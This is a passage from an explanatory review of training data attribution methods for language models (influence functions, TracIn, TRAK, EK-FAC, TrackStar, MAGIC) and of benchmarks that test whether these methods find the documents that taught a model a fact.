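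Koh and Liang showed the effect of the inverse Hessian in a logistic regression model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training images that made the model worse at recognising a test image of a 7 were themselves 7s that looked very different from it. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula scored every 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With the full formula, the estimates for a ten-digit version of the model closely matched the results of removing single images and retraining.

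### Cheaper approximations

A model with eight billion parameters has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹ × gradient(q) step by step without writing out the Hessian. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They run this procedure once per query, then multiply the result by each document's gradient.

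Even this takes a lot of computation for language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that the iterative calculation can take thousands of steps per query. It also requires the gradient of every candidate document, which researchers usually had to recompute for each query. Before their work, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

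TracIn, a method from 2020, drops the curvature altogether. Whenever the model trains on a document, the parameters move along that document's gradient, and multiplying by the query's gradient estimates how much the move changed the loss on the query. TracIn adds up these estimates:

TracIn(z, q) = sum over the training steps t that used z of: learning rate × gradient of q at step t · gradient of z at step t

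In practice, researchers evaluate the gradients at a few saved checkpoints. Sindlinger and colleagues use only the finished model, a version they call GradSim. It takes far less compute than the other methods they test because it needs only one compressed gradient per document and no estimate of curvature. In the invented example above, it would rank the list of engravers first.

TRAK treats the neural network as a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's own gradients, so Park and colleagues can apply the corrected formula for logistic regression. They compress the gradients by random projection and use a few trained models instead of the thousands that retraining methods need. TRAK predicted the effects of changing the training data well for image classifiers and small fine-tuned language models, but Chang and colleagues had very little success using it to trace facts among 19.6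 million sentences.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, uses more computation to approximate the Hessian. It first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of curvature for each weight matrix. In the largest of Chang and colleagues' models, one such matrix has 4,096 by 16,384 weights, and its block would still have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. EK-FAC then assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. Under this assumption, two much smaller matrices determine the whole block. They have 285 million entries in total, and one pass over the training data is enough to estimate them. The "eigenvalue correction" reduces the error from the independence assumption but requires another pass.

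Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To do so, they used only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. One of the two methods they used to reduce document gradient computations was query batching, in which they computed each document's gradient once and compared it with dozens of queries. To fit a batch into memory, they had to simplify the query gradients, which may affect the scores. On a small set of queries, Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 between batching and two other ways of applying the same kind of curvature estimate.

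The other device was TF-IDF filtering, which picks candidate documents by the words they share with the query, much as BM25 does. A document that shares no words with the query never gets an influence score, so the filter itself guarantees some of the agreement between attribution and search.

### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues wanted to score every passage in C4, for thousands of queries, without filtering. Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage into one vector, stores it, and reuses it for every query:

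score(z, q) = Ḡ(z) · Ḡ(q)

Ḡ(z) = G(z) / length of G(z)

G(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × [gradient(z) / √V]

V corrects for parameters that have large gradients on almost every document and would otherwise dominate the score. Adafactor, the optimizer Chang and colleagues used for training, already keeps an estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient (the "second moment"). Dividing each gradient by the square root of this estimate puts the gradients on a similar scale and roughly corrects for curvature, treating each parameter separately. This division has to come before the compression, which mixes the parameters together.

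P is a random projection that compresses the gradients. The full gradients of an eight-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages would take up about 12 million terabytes at four bytes per number. P replaces each gradient with 65,536 random combinations of its entries, which approximately preserve the products between gradients. The resulting index still takes up 87 terabytes, while an infini-gram index of the same corpus would need about 1.1 terabytes. For the largest model, TrackStar's results were still improving with more dimensions when Chang and colleagues reached their memory limit. They suspect that facts need many dimensions because separate facts about a huge number of people and places are hard to compress.

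R stands in for the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimate it from the products of the compressed gradients with themselves, and mix an estimate from the training passages with one from the queries:

R = λ × R(queries) + (1 − λ) × R(training passages)

For C4, Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99. Their prompts follow templates such as "was born in the city of", so the queries' gradients share large components that have nothing to do with David. These components are large in R(queries), and multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks them. They chose this λ to suppress roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 components. The correction deliberately lowers the ranking of passages from which the model learned to complete such a template, even though those passages did influence the answer. They concede that the choice of what to suppress is somewhat subjective.

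Dividing by length keeps passages from scoring high merely because they are long. A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so if a page printed the list of engravers ten times, its gradient in the table above might grow from 3 to 30 and its curvature-corrected score from 1 to 10, far above the biography's 2.33. After the division, the list scores 0.58 however often the page repeats it, and the biography scores 0.93. When Chang and colleagues left out this step, long irrelevant passages often ranked highest.

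However, a score between −1 and 1 no longer estimates how much the loss would change. A passage with a tiny gradient in exactly the right direction scores 1. TrackStar therefore ranks passages by how specifically they move the model towards the answer, and a highly ranked passage may move it only slightly.

Researchers can run all these steps with Bergson, a software library for data attribution. Bergson's *Trackstar* page describes a single command that fits the corrections on the training documents and the queries, mixes these corrections, and scores the documents. By default, it suppresses the same 1,000 components. Sindlinger and colleagues used the library and followed its developers in leaving out the division by √V, so results for "TrackStar" in different papers can come from slightly different formulas.

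TrackStar and EK-FAC also estimate curvature differently. TrackStar uses gradients for the tokens that occurred in the text, while EK-FAC uses gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, which in theory gives a more accurate estimate.

### When the model is not at a minimum

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a single minimum, and the methods that approximate its inverse Hessian inherit this assumption. *Steering by Influence* (2026) objects that modern networks have many optima and that training usually stops at none of them. The loss at the stopping point may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and then the formula is undefined. TracIn does not need the assumption, because it adds up the effects of individual training steps.

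Practitioners get around this by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature. They also add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. (This λ is not TrackStar's mixing weight.) Researchers choose λ for numerical reasons, to make the inverse possible, but it also changes the result and can change the ranking. In the one-parameter example, λ = 1 halves the predicted move, so the formula gives θ = 1.83 instead of 1.67. In the two-parameter example, with λ = 10, the list of engravers scores 9/19 = 0.47 and the biography scores 3/19 + 1/10.5 = 0.25, so the list ranks first again. With very strong damping, the ranking is the same as for plain gradient similarity.

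In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why influence estimates for neural networks often fail to match retraining. One reason is that retraining from scratch begins with new random parameters and may end at a different optimum, while the formula only describes what happens near the current one. Koh and Liang avoided this problem in their test on a neural network by removing a training image and continuing training from the existing parameters. Another reason is damping, because it acts as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.

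Unfinished training also contributes to the mismatch. If the developers stopped before reaching the minimum of the loss, a model retrained without one document may differ mainly because it has trained for longer. Bae and colleagues argue that the influence function is more useful than retraining in this case, since the extra training has nothing to do with the document. These three causes accounted for most of the mismatch. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

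Bae and colleagues then identified a quantity that the damped formula estimates well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained model would change if we reduced the weight of one document while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions close to what they were. Across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, influence estimates agreed closely with the PBRF even where they failed to predict the results of retraining.

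For David, the score of a biography estimates how much the probability of "Paris" would fall if someone made the finished model worse at predicting that biography while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. This differs from estimating how a model would have developed if the biography had never been in the corpus. Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training. They checked EK-FAC against the PBRF but left open how well the PBRF describes training itself.

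Using only the finished model also makes it harder to trace facts that the model learned early. Once the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.999, the sentence about David's birthplace produces almost no gradient, because little loss is left to reduce. Dividing by length doesn't help, since the rest of the biography still has its full gradient and now makes up nearly all of the passage's vector. Chang and colleagues suspect that a similar effect occurs for the most common facts in their data. TracIn is less affected if the saved checkpoints include some from before the model learned the fact.

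### Variation between training runs

The true effect of removing a document varies from one training run to the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the model from each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines a document's influence as the change in the whole distribution when the document is removed.

Comparing the full distribution of results across training runs can reveal influential documents that an average would hide. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.6 in every run with a certain page, while without it half the runs give 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so by the usual measure the page had no influence, even though removing it makes the probability vary between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem, where removing one point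 barely shifted the average prediction but made the runs disagree much more. Their method also found images of handwritten digits that changed the spread of the results without much effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed these effects.

They also prove, under certain assumptions, that after long enough training the influence function approximates the result of differentiating through the training run itself. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, so it may explain why the formula works as well as it does on networks that violate its original assumptions.

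### Differentiating through training

Training produces the final parameters through many small steps, each of which depends on the documents used in it. One can therefore calculate, step by step, how a slight change in a document's weight affects the final parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this unrolled differentiation and report that it tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation.

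If the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and each training step covers half the remaining distance to 2, then after two steps θ is 1.5 and its derivative with respect to the weight of (1, 3) is 0.58. After many steps the derivative settles at 0.33, which is the value the influence function gives. It is higher early in training because (1, 3) also makes the model approach 2 faster. Unrolling therefore accounts for the training path and for stopping early, but it is still a linear estimate, and even after many steps it doesn't match the 0.5 that retraining gives.

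Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) uses this approach for neural networks. The derivative through the whole run, called a metagradient, has one entry per training document. Adding up the entries for any set of documents predicts the effect of removing that set. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), these predictions have been nearly perfect. MAGIC is the strongest reply to the doubts about influence functions, because it needs no damping and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

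But every query needs its own forward and backward pass through training, which takes about as much compute as the training run itself. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, a hundred prompts would occupy the original training machines for roughly 13 years. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many queries. The training procedure must also respond predictably to small changes in the data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but only after the training algorithm was changed to give it this property. An existing model's training run may not have had it.

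MAGIC predicts what the same training run, with the same random numbers, would have produced from different data. Averaging these predictions over several runs gives the effect on a typical model, whereas a method that predicts only the average can be wrong about any particular model. Someone asking where this model learned David's birthplace needs the prediction for that model's run. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next corpus would probably prefer the average.

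### Other yardsticks for the scores

Researchers often leave out many documents at once because the effect of removing one can be hard to distinguish from the differences between training runs. Park and colleagues turn this into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score. They train models on random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset, and check whether subsets with higher totals also produce higher values of the output being studied. The score is the rank correlation between the totals and the output values, so 1 means that the method ranked all the subsets correctly.

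In the one-parameter example, the three points have scores of −0.33, 0 and 0.33 for their effect on θ. The three possible pairs have totals of −0.33, 0 and 0.33, and retraining on them gives θ = 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The totals put the pairs in the correct order, so the test score is a perfect 1, even though the formula predicted θ = 1.67 for the first pair and retraining gave 1.5. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the predicted effects are the right size.

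Adding up scores also fails when documents are redundant. Suppose either of two pages is enough to teach a model David's birthplace. About a quarter of random half-size subsets contain neither page, and only models trained on those subsets lack the fact. Adding the second page to a subset that already has the first changes nothing, but its score raises the total by as much as it would if the first page were absent.

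Park and colleagues estimate that the test needs 100 to 500 trained models. They ran it on image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned for a question-answering task. Influence functions did poorly there, while TRAK did as well as a method that fits its scores directly to the results of retraining, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. The test is too expensive to run on a large model. Retraining the same Olmo 3 model 100 times on half its data would cost about $140 million.

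Chang and colleagues instead give the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage, which they call a tail-patch step, and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. This is computationally practical, but it favours gradient methods. The product of two gradients estimates how one small training step on a document changes the query's loss, so the test measures something much closer to what these methods calculate than to the effect of removing the passage before training.

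Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose a more practical standard in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments. They want to judge attribution by whether it helps developers choose better pretraining data. A list of influential documents isn't enough, because a page that taught the last model a fact may add nothing if developers give it more weight next time. They therefore propose that researchers use attribution to find out what kind of text helps, turn this into a selection rule, and try the rule on a new corpus. The rule would have to beat rules that need less computation, such as filtering by a quality classifier, with the same total computation, including the computation used for attribution. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if such rules don't do better.

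Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find the training documents that made a 160-million-parameter model produce toxic text. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. When they inspected the documents, they found that some of the high scores came from common function words and from odd tokens in harmless documents. They then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries and, during training, penalised only the remaining dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of all tokens. This reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

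Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a successful change to the data does not confirm the explanation behind it. A selection rule can improve the next model even if the documents that inspired the rule had little effect on what the previous model learned.

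## Do attribution methods find the documents that state a fact?

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. It tests whether a method can find the training examples that taught a model a fact.

### Teaching a model new facts

Nobody knows which pretraining document taught a model a given fact, so Akyürek and colleagues taught a model new facts from documents they had chosen. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google model with 580 million parameters, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset held 1.56 million examples made from sentences in Wikipedia summaries, each with a name hidden for the model to fill in. They kept only the questions that mT5 had failed before fine-tuning (the correct answer was not among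 its top three) and got right afterwards. If the model learned these facts from the fine-tuning data, the sentences that state them should be the sources.

Computing gradients for every example would have taken too long, so each method ranked a shortlist. It contained all the supporting examples for the question, BM25's 100 best results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. This makes the methods that use the model look better than they would if they ranked every example, because the shortlist leaves out most of the examples they might wrongly rank near the top. It doesn't inflate BM25's results, because BM25's 100 best results are all on the list.

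The table gives the MRR of each method in its best setting. TracIn multiplies gradients, while the embedding method compares the model's internal activations on the question with those on the training example. The synthetic facts are described below.

| Method | Real facts | Synthetic facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 0.68 | 1.00 |

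BM25 performed best on real facts, without using the model or any tuning. For the fact that the BBC employs the presenter Mishal Husain, BM25 and TracIn both ranked the same supporting sentence first. TracIn's next two results were about other people named Husain, one a Pakistani physicist and the other a man born in Kuching.

The answer key also favours word matching. One question asks what Kenneth Leighton plays, and the expected answer is "piano". The key accepts a sentence saying that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a fantasia for piano. The sentence contains his name and the word "piano" but doesn't say that he played the instrument. BM25's top three results were all versions of this sentence, and all three were counted as correct.

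A more serious problem is that mT5 may already have partly learned the facts it failed to produce, since its pretraining corpus included all of Wikipedia. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation: if the model has little left to learn from a sentence, the gradients carry little signal. One of their results suggests that this happened here. TracIn found the supporting sentences more often with gradients from pretraining (0.62) than from the fine-tuning that had supposedly taught the facts (0.49).

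They therefore built a second dataset of 50,000 invented facts about 5,000 invented entities, which no earlier document could contain. One example is "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII". Each entity appears under four names, two with Arabic numerals and two with Roman numerals, and each relation has two wordings. BM25 split the text at spaces, so it treated "entity-4" and "IV-entity" as unrelated terms.

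TracIn did better than BM25 on these facts. It ranked a supporting example first for every question, and 99.5% of its top ten results were correct, compared with 52% for BM25. TracIn's scores are upper bounds because of the shortlist, but they still show that a gradient method can identify the source of a fact when the model has just learned it and the wording varies. BM25's lead on real facts came at least partly from shared names and from facts that the model already knew.

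### Removing the documents and training again

TRAK scored higher than TracIn, but both scored lower than BM25. Park and colleagues ran the real-fact benchmark on a smaller version of mT5 with 300 million parameters, and added 300 distractors to the supporting examples for each question. TRAK's MRR was 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. They then tested whether the model had really learned its facts from the examples in the answer key.

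They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They made three reduced training sets, each missing a different group of examples, and fine-tuned the original model separately on each set. They then asked the 50 questions again and averaged the results over eight models.

| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
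| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All examples that the answer key lists as supporting | 10,780 | 12% |

The models still got about 44 of the 50 questions right after all the sentences stating the facts were removed, and about 33 right after the examples TRAK selected were removed. If the models had learned each fact from the sentences that state it, removing those sentences should have made them get nearly all the questions wrong.

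Park and colleagues offer several explanations. The answer key may have missed some supporting sentences. The model may also have combined facts. For example, "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" together show which country has the largest pyramid, but neither does alone. Or the model may have learned a language pattern. A sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help a model work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

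Saturation is another possible explanation. If mT5 had already learned most of these facts from Wikipedia, fine-tuning may mainly have taught it how to answer this type of question. Removing the sentences that state the facts would then do little harm, while removing examples that teach the form of the answer could do more.

The comparison between TRAK and BM25 is the most informative, because the groups of examples removed for each were almost the same size. TRAK clearly found examples that mattered more to the model's answers. The smaller falls in accuracy are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues measured them from a baseline of 100%, because they chose facts that the fine-tuned model got right. A second run on the full data might also have missed a few of these facts by chance.

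Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low score comes from the benchmark, not from a flaw in TRAK. They argue that finding text that supports an answer is a different task from finding the text that caused it. Web search may be enough for the first task, but the second requires a method that depends on the model. Their experiment supports this distinction for fine-tuning. It doesn't show that TRAK had found the sources of the facts, since two thirds of the answers also remained after the text TRAK selected was removed.

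### Tracing facts to pretraining

Chang and colleagues moved the test to pretraining, using an eight-billion-parameter model trained on two passes through the 160 billion tokens of C4. They took 1.2 million facts from Wikipedia, covering 97 relations such as birthplace, native language and occupation. For each fact, they counted the C4 passages that mention both of its entities, for example David and Paris. They drew a sample of 5,415 facts, with about as many rare facts as common ones, and limited the number that none of their models could answer. The largest model therefore got about 71% of the sample right, but only 32% of the full set.

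Each method had to find documents that supported the correct answer, whether or not the model gave that answer. In one experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia summaries, and an average of 2.5 sentences supported each fact. In the other, they searched all 365 million passages of C4.

The Wikipedia sentences came with annotations, but nobody had marked which C4 passages support which facts, so Chang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to judge whether one text entails another. The model scores each passage in a moving window of three sentences, and the passage counts as supporting the fact if its best window scores at least 0.5. To check the model, they read 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages without knowing which were which, and found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Just over half of the errors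 were borderline cases, in which the passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it.

Correcting for errors of this size narrows the gaps between methods but doesn't close them. For example, the classifier might accept 60% of one method's passages and 25% of another's. If 13% of the accepted passages are wrong and 11% of the rejected ones are right, the true shares are about 57% and 30%.

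Chang and colleagues measured influence with the tail-patch score. This is the change in the answer's probability after the model takes one extra training step on a retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining. If a step on the page about David raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.620 to 0.629, that page scores +0.9%. The researchers restored the model before testing the next passage. A method's score is the average over the top ten passages it retrieves for each fact.

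| Method | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Tail-patch, Wikipedia sentences | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated supporting sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Gecko is a Google model that turns texts into vectors, which can be compared to find texts with similar meanings. Like BM25, it does not use the model under study. Both were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. On C4, BM25 had a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts and TrackStar for 51.5%, which is still a good result in a corpus of 365 million passages. But a training step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as a step on one of BM25's.

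When Chang and colleagues repeated the earlier test with 300 distractors, TRAK got an MRR of 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' result. With 19.6 million candidates, its MRR was 0.001. A short list can hide a method's errors. Suppose that a method wrongly scores one irrelevant sentence in a million above the correct one. Among 300 distractors, it will almost always rank the correct sentence first, but among 19.6 million sentences, about 20 will rank above the correct one, which gives a reciprocal rank of about 0.05. The short lists also contained a high proportion of correct answers. The average question in FTRACE has 83 supporting examples, so with 300 distractors more than a fifth of the candidates would be correct.

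Chang and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to how TRAK reduces the weight of training examples that the model already predicts well. TRAK applies this correction once per example, and when they applied it to each token instead, MRR rose from 0.001 to 0.122. TRAK also doesn't divide gradients by their length. A training step on TRAK's top sentences made the correct answers slightly less probable, so Park and colleagues' defence, that the answer key doesn't list the influential examples, doesn't explain TRAK's failure here.

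TrackStar's agreement with the answer key also comes partly from its correction for the template the queries share. On the Wikipedia sentences, this correction raised MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 compared with an ordinary curvature correction, but the tail-patch score barely changed (from +0.87% to +0.90%). MRR therefore depends partly on the researchers' decision to discount the template, as well as on what influenced the model.

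### What TrackStar found instead

TrackStar's top passages often don't state the fact. To see what they contain, Chang and colleagues sorted the top ten for each fact by whether the passage supports the answer, mentions both entities without supporting it, mentions only one, or mentions neither. They also counted partial matches, such as a shared surname. For moderately common facts, whose entities occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top passages supported the answer. Another 40% matched at least part of an entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

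For rarer facts, partial matches were more common. For Lars Johansson, whose language the dataset gives as Swedish, TrackStar's first passage was a genealogical note about Lars Johan Larsson. For the fact that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, it returned an article about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec. In these cases, as with Alemayehu Shumye, the model may have had little information beyond the name. A passage can also match the relation but neither entity. For example, the top result for "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.

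Some passages support the answer through a short inference. For example, the model correctly gives Dutch as the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. TrackStar's first passage doesn't mention his language, but it says he was born in Amsterdam and his ancestors came from the Netherlands. A person would guess Dutch from this passage, but the classifier correctly rejects it because it doesn't entail the answer.

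Other results are noise. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit", the first passage advertises a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. TrackStar also sometimes returns long or repetitive texts, even though it scales each gradient to unit length. When the model wrongly named English as the language of "Présent", the third passage repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" many times. This passage is harder to classify, since such a text could well strengthen the model's prior for "English".

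Chang and colleagues also print the first passage for ten randomly chosen facts. Only one of the passages clearly states the fact. It is a news item about Fran Drescher's wedding that calls her the star of *Happily Divorced*.

The share of supporting and matching passages that TrackStar retrieved fell for facts whose entities occur together in more than 10,000 passages, even though there is so much support to find. Some of these "facts" are artefacts of the dataset, such as "City is located in the following country: United States", where "City" was meant as a name but matches an ordinary noun. Chang and colleagues also suspect saturation, since the model probably learned early on that Munich is in Germany. TrackStar's first result for the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

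For comparison, Chang and colleagues also used TrackStar to look for the sources of the largest model's wrong answers, which it gave for 1,592 of the sampled facts. Only 7.1% of the top ten passages supported these answers. Many of the supported answers were actually correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the dataset expected Australia, but there is also a Victoria Park in London. Most of the other passages were partial matches, as one would expect if the model was guessing from partial information.

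### Does this show that support and influence come apart?

Chang and colleagues conclude that there is a "misalignment" between supporting a fact and influencing the model's answer. Their strongest evidence is that a training step on an annotated supporting sentence raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, while a step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised it by 0.90%. The result held with two other sets of prompt templates, where TrackStar's tail-patch scores were again more than twice as high as BM25's. It also held when they scored only the first result for each fact instead of averaging over ten passages. TrackStar's score was then +1.90%, compared with +0.81% for BM25 and +0.89% for the annotated sentences.

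But a tail-patch step trains a finished model on a document, whereas influence concerns what would have happened if the document had been missing from training. If the model learned David's birthplace from 50 biographies, training on one of them again would change little because the model has already learned the fact, so each biography's tail-patch score would be close to zero. Yet if all 50 had been missing, the model might never have learned it.

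The two questions differ even more in the Wikipedia experiment, because Chang and colleagues trained the model on C4, not on this collection of sentences. A high score in this experiment shows what the model could learn from a sentence now, even if that sentence was never in its training data. The C4 experiment is better in this respect because every candidate was part of the training data.

We can look for saturation by separating the facts the model knows from those it doesn't. Chang and colleagues report tail-patch scores for the Wikipedia sentences split this way.

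| Sentences used for the extra step | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated supporting sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25's top ten | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| TrackStar's top ten | +0.69% | +1.42% |

The supporting sentences have less than half the effect of TrackStar's choices for facts the model already knows, but more than three quarters of the effect for facts it gets wrong. We would expect this if the model learns facts well from supporting sentences but gains little from them once it knows the facts. Early in pretraining, the model gets almost every fact wrong, so the right-hand column, which covers those facts, is probably the better guide to how it learns.

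But saturation doesn't explain the whole difference. TrackStar is still ahead in the right-hand column, even though its average includes its tenth-best sentence. Most facts have only a few annotated sentences to average. Facts that a model still gets wrong after two passes through C4 may also be unusual.

The tail-patch score also doesn't distinguish learning a fact from becoming more likely to give a certain answer. A list of engravers born in Paris might raise the probability of "Paris" for David, but it would do the same for a painter from Lyon. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the probability also rises for people born elsewhere. Chang and colleagues point out that the score places no limit on how much a passage changes the model's other predictions. The page that repeats "only available in English" could therefore get a high score for any question about language.

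Later papers have calculated the score differently and sometimes made stronger claims about it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes it as a measure of the "direct, causal impact" of training examples. The score does measure a causal effect, but it is the effect of training on the examples once more at the end of training. In that paper, the score is the change in log-probability after training on all the top documents in one batch, so it is not comparable with Chang and colleagues' scores.

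*LoRIF* (2026) used tail-patch scores and a language model's ratings of relevance to test attribution methods on the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. A method based on similarity between the model's internal representations found training examples that looked related to the query but had much lower tail-patch scores than those found by gradient methods. LoRIF, the gradient method the paper introduces, improved both relevance and tail-patch score. Relevance and influence can therefore differ, but improving one does not necessarily mean sacrificing the other, and some of TrackStar's irrelevant results may be errors that a better method would avoid.

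A more direct test is to remove the top documents and retrain the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* does this in an experiment with five queries from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. It also objects to tracing human-written answers to handmade prompts, and instead traces whole sentences that the model generated. The objection applies to part of Chang and colleagues' experiment, because for facts that the model gets wrong, they looked for the sources of an answer it doesn't give.

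Park and colleagues removed documents and retrained, which is the right test of influence, but they did so in fine-tuning, with facts the model may have seen before. Chang and colleagues studied pretraining but measured only the effect of one further training step. Their results show that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones the finished model would gain most from. The model may still have originally learned many of its facts from documents that state them.

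### Do larger models rely more on supporting documents?

Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training. The documents TrackStar scores highest are more likely to state the fact when the model is larger or trained for longer. In their slides, they make the stronger claim that larger and longer-trained models "rely more on training examples that actually imply individual facts".

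This is plausible. A small model with little information about David has to rely on his name sounding French, while a large one may have learned something specific to him. But the MRR could also rise because TrackStar is more precise on larger models. If a large model represents David separately from other French painters, the gradients of texts about him will be easier to distinguish from those of texts about the others, whatever the model originally learned from.

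The trend doesn't seem to come just from larger models knowing more of the answers. For the largest model, TrackStar's MRR was slightly lower for facts the model got right (0.358) than for facts it got wrong (0.379). Retraining models of different sizes without the supporting documents would be a better test. If larger models rely more on these documents, they should lose more of the facts. Even for the largest model, the examples TrackStar retrieved had more effect than the annotated sentences, so Chang and colleagues don't expect support and influence to converge completely.

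### When BM25 fails

BM25 does so well in these experiments partly because a fact about two named entities is easy to find by their names. The way Chang and colleagues annotate Wikipedia sentences adds to this advantage. If a summary states a fact, they count any sentence in it that mentions both entities as supporting that fact. They acknowledge that this rule slightly favours word matching, but without it the annotations would have missed many supporting sentences.

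*FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) rephrased the FTRACE questions with an automatic paraphraser, and the share of questions for which BM25's first result was correct fell from 83% to 62%. The facts and training examples were unchanged, so the drop came from the wording alone.

They also tested BM25 on texts that contradict each other. VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions to Wikipedia, pairs claims with passages that support or refute them, often with only a number changed. One claim is that the media company Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's first result puts the figure at 221 million, which supports the claim, and its second puts it at 95 million, which contradicts it. The third result is about a franchise that has sold more than 26 million units.

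Chen and colleagues' own method, FASTTRACK, sorts the training texts into clusters of similar meaning before any query arrives, and GPT-4 writes keywords for each cluster. For each query, FASTTRACK selects the clusters whose keywords resemble it. GPT-4 then reads the texts in those clusters, fifteen at a time, and marks whether each one supports the claim.

The comparison uses F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Each corpus contained 10,000 texts.

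| Method | F1 on FTRACE | F1 on VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.02 | not tested |
| Embedding similarity | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| FASTTRACK | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Part of FASTTRACK's lead comes from using F1 to score ranked lists. BM25 has to return the same number of texts for every query, even if one fact has three supporting texts and another has a hundred, while FASTTRACK can return as many as GPT-4 accepts. But BM25 also can't recognise contradictions, and a better cut-off wouldn't change that. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the VitaminC corpus to 100,000 texts, F1 fell only slightly, to 0.53 for BM25 and 0.88 for FASTTRACK.

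GPT-4 makes different mistakes from BM25. It rejected a text about the Premier of Taiwan because the query used the Premier's other title, President of the Executive Yuan. It also accepted a report of 182 COVID-19 cases in Kerala on 28 March as proof that there had been more than 20 by 14 March. FASTTRACK can also miss a text before GPT-4 judges it, if the keywords for the text's cluster don't cover the fact. On FTRACE, this limited recall to 0.83 even with a perfect judge.

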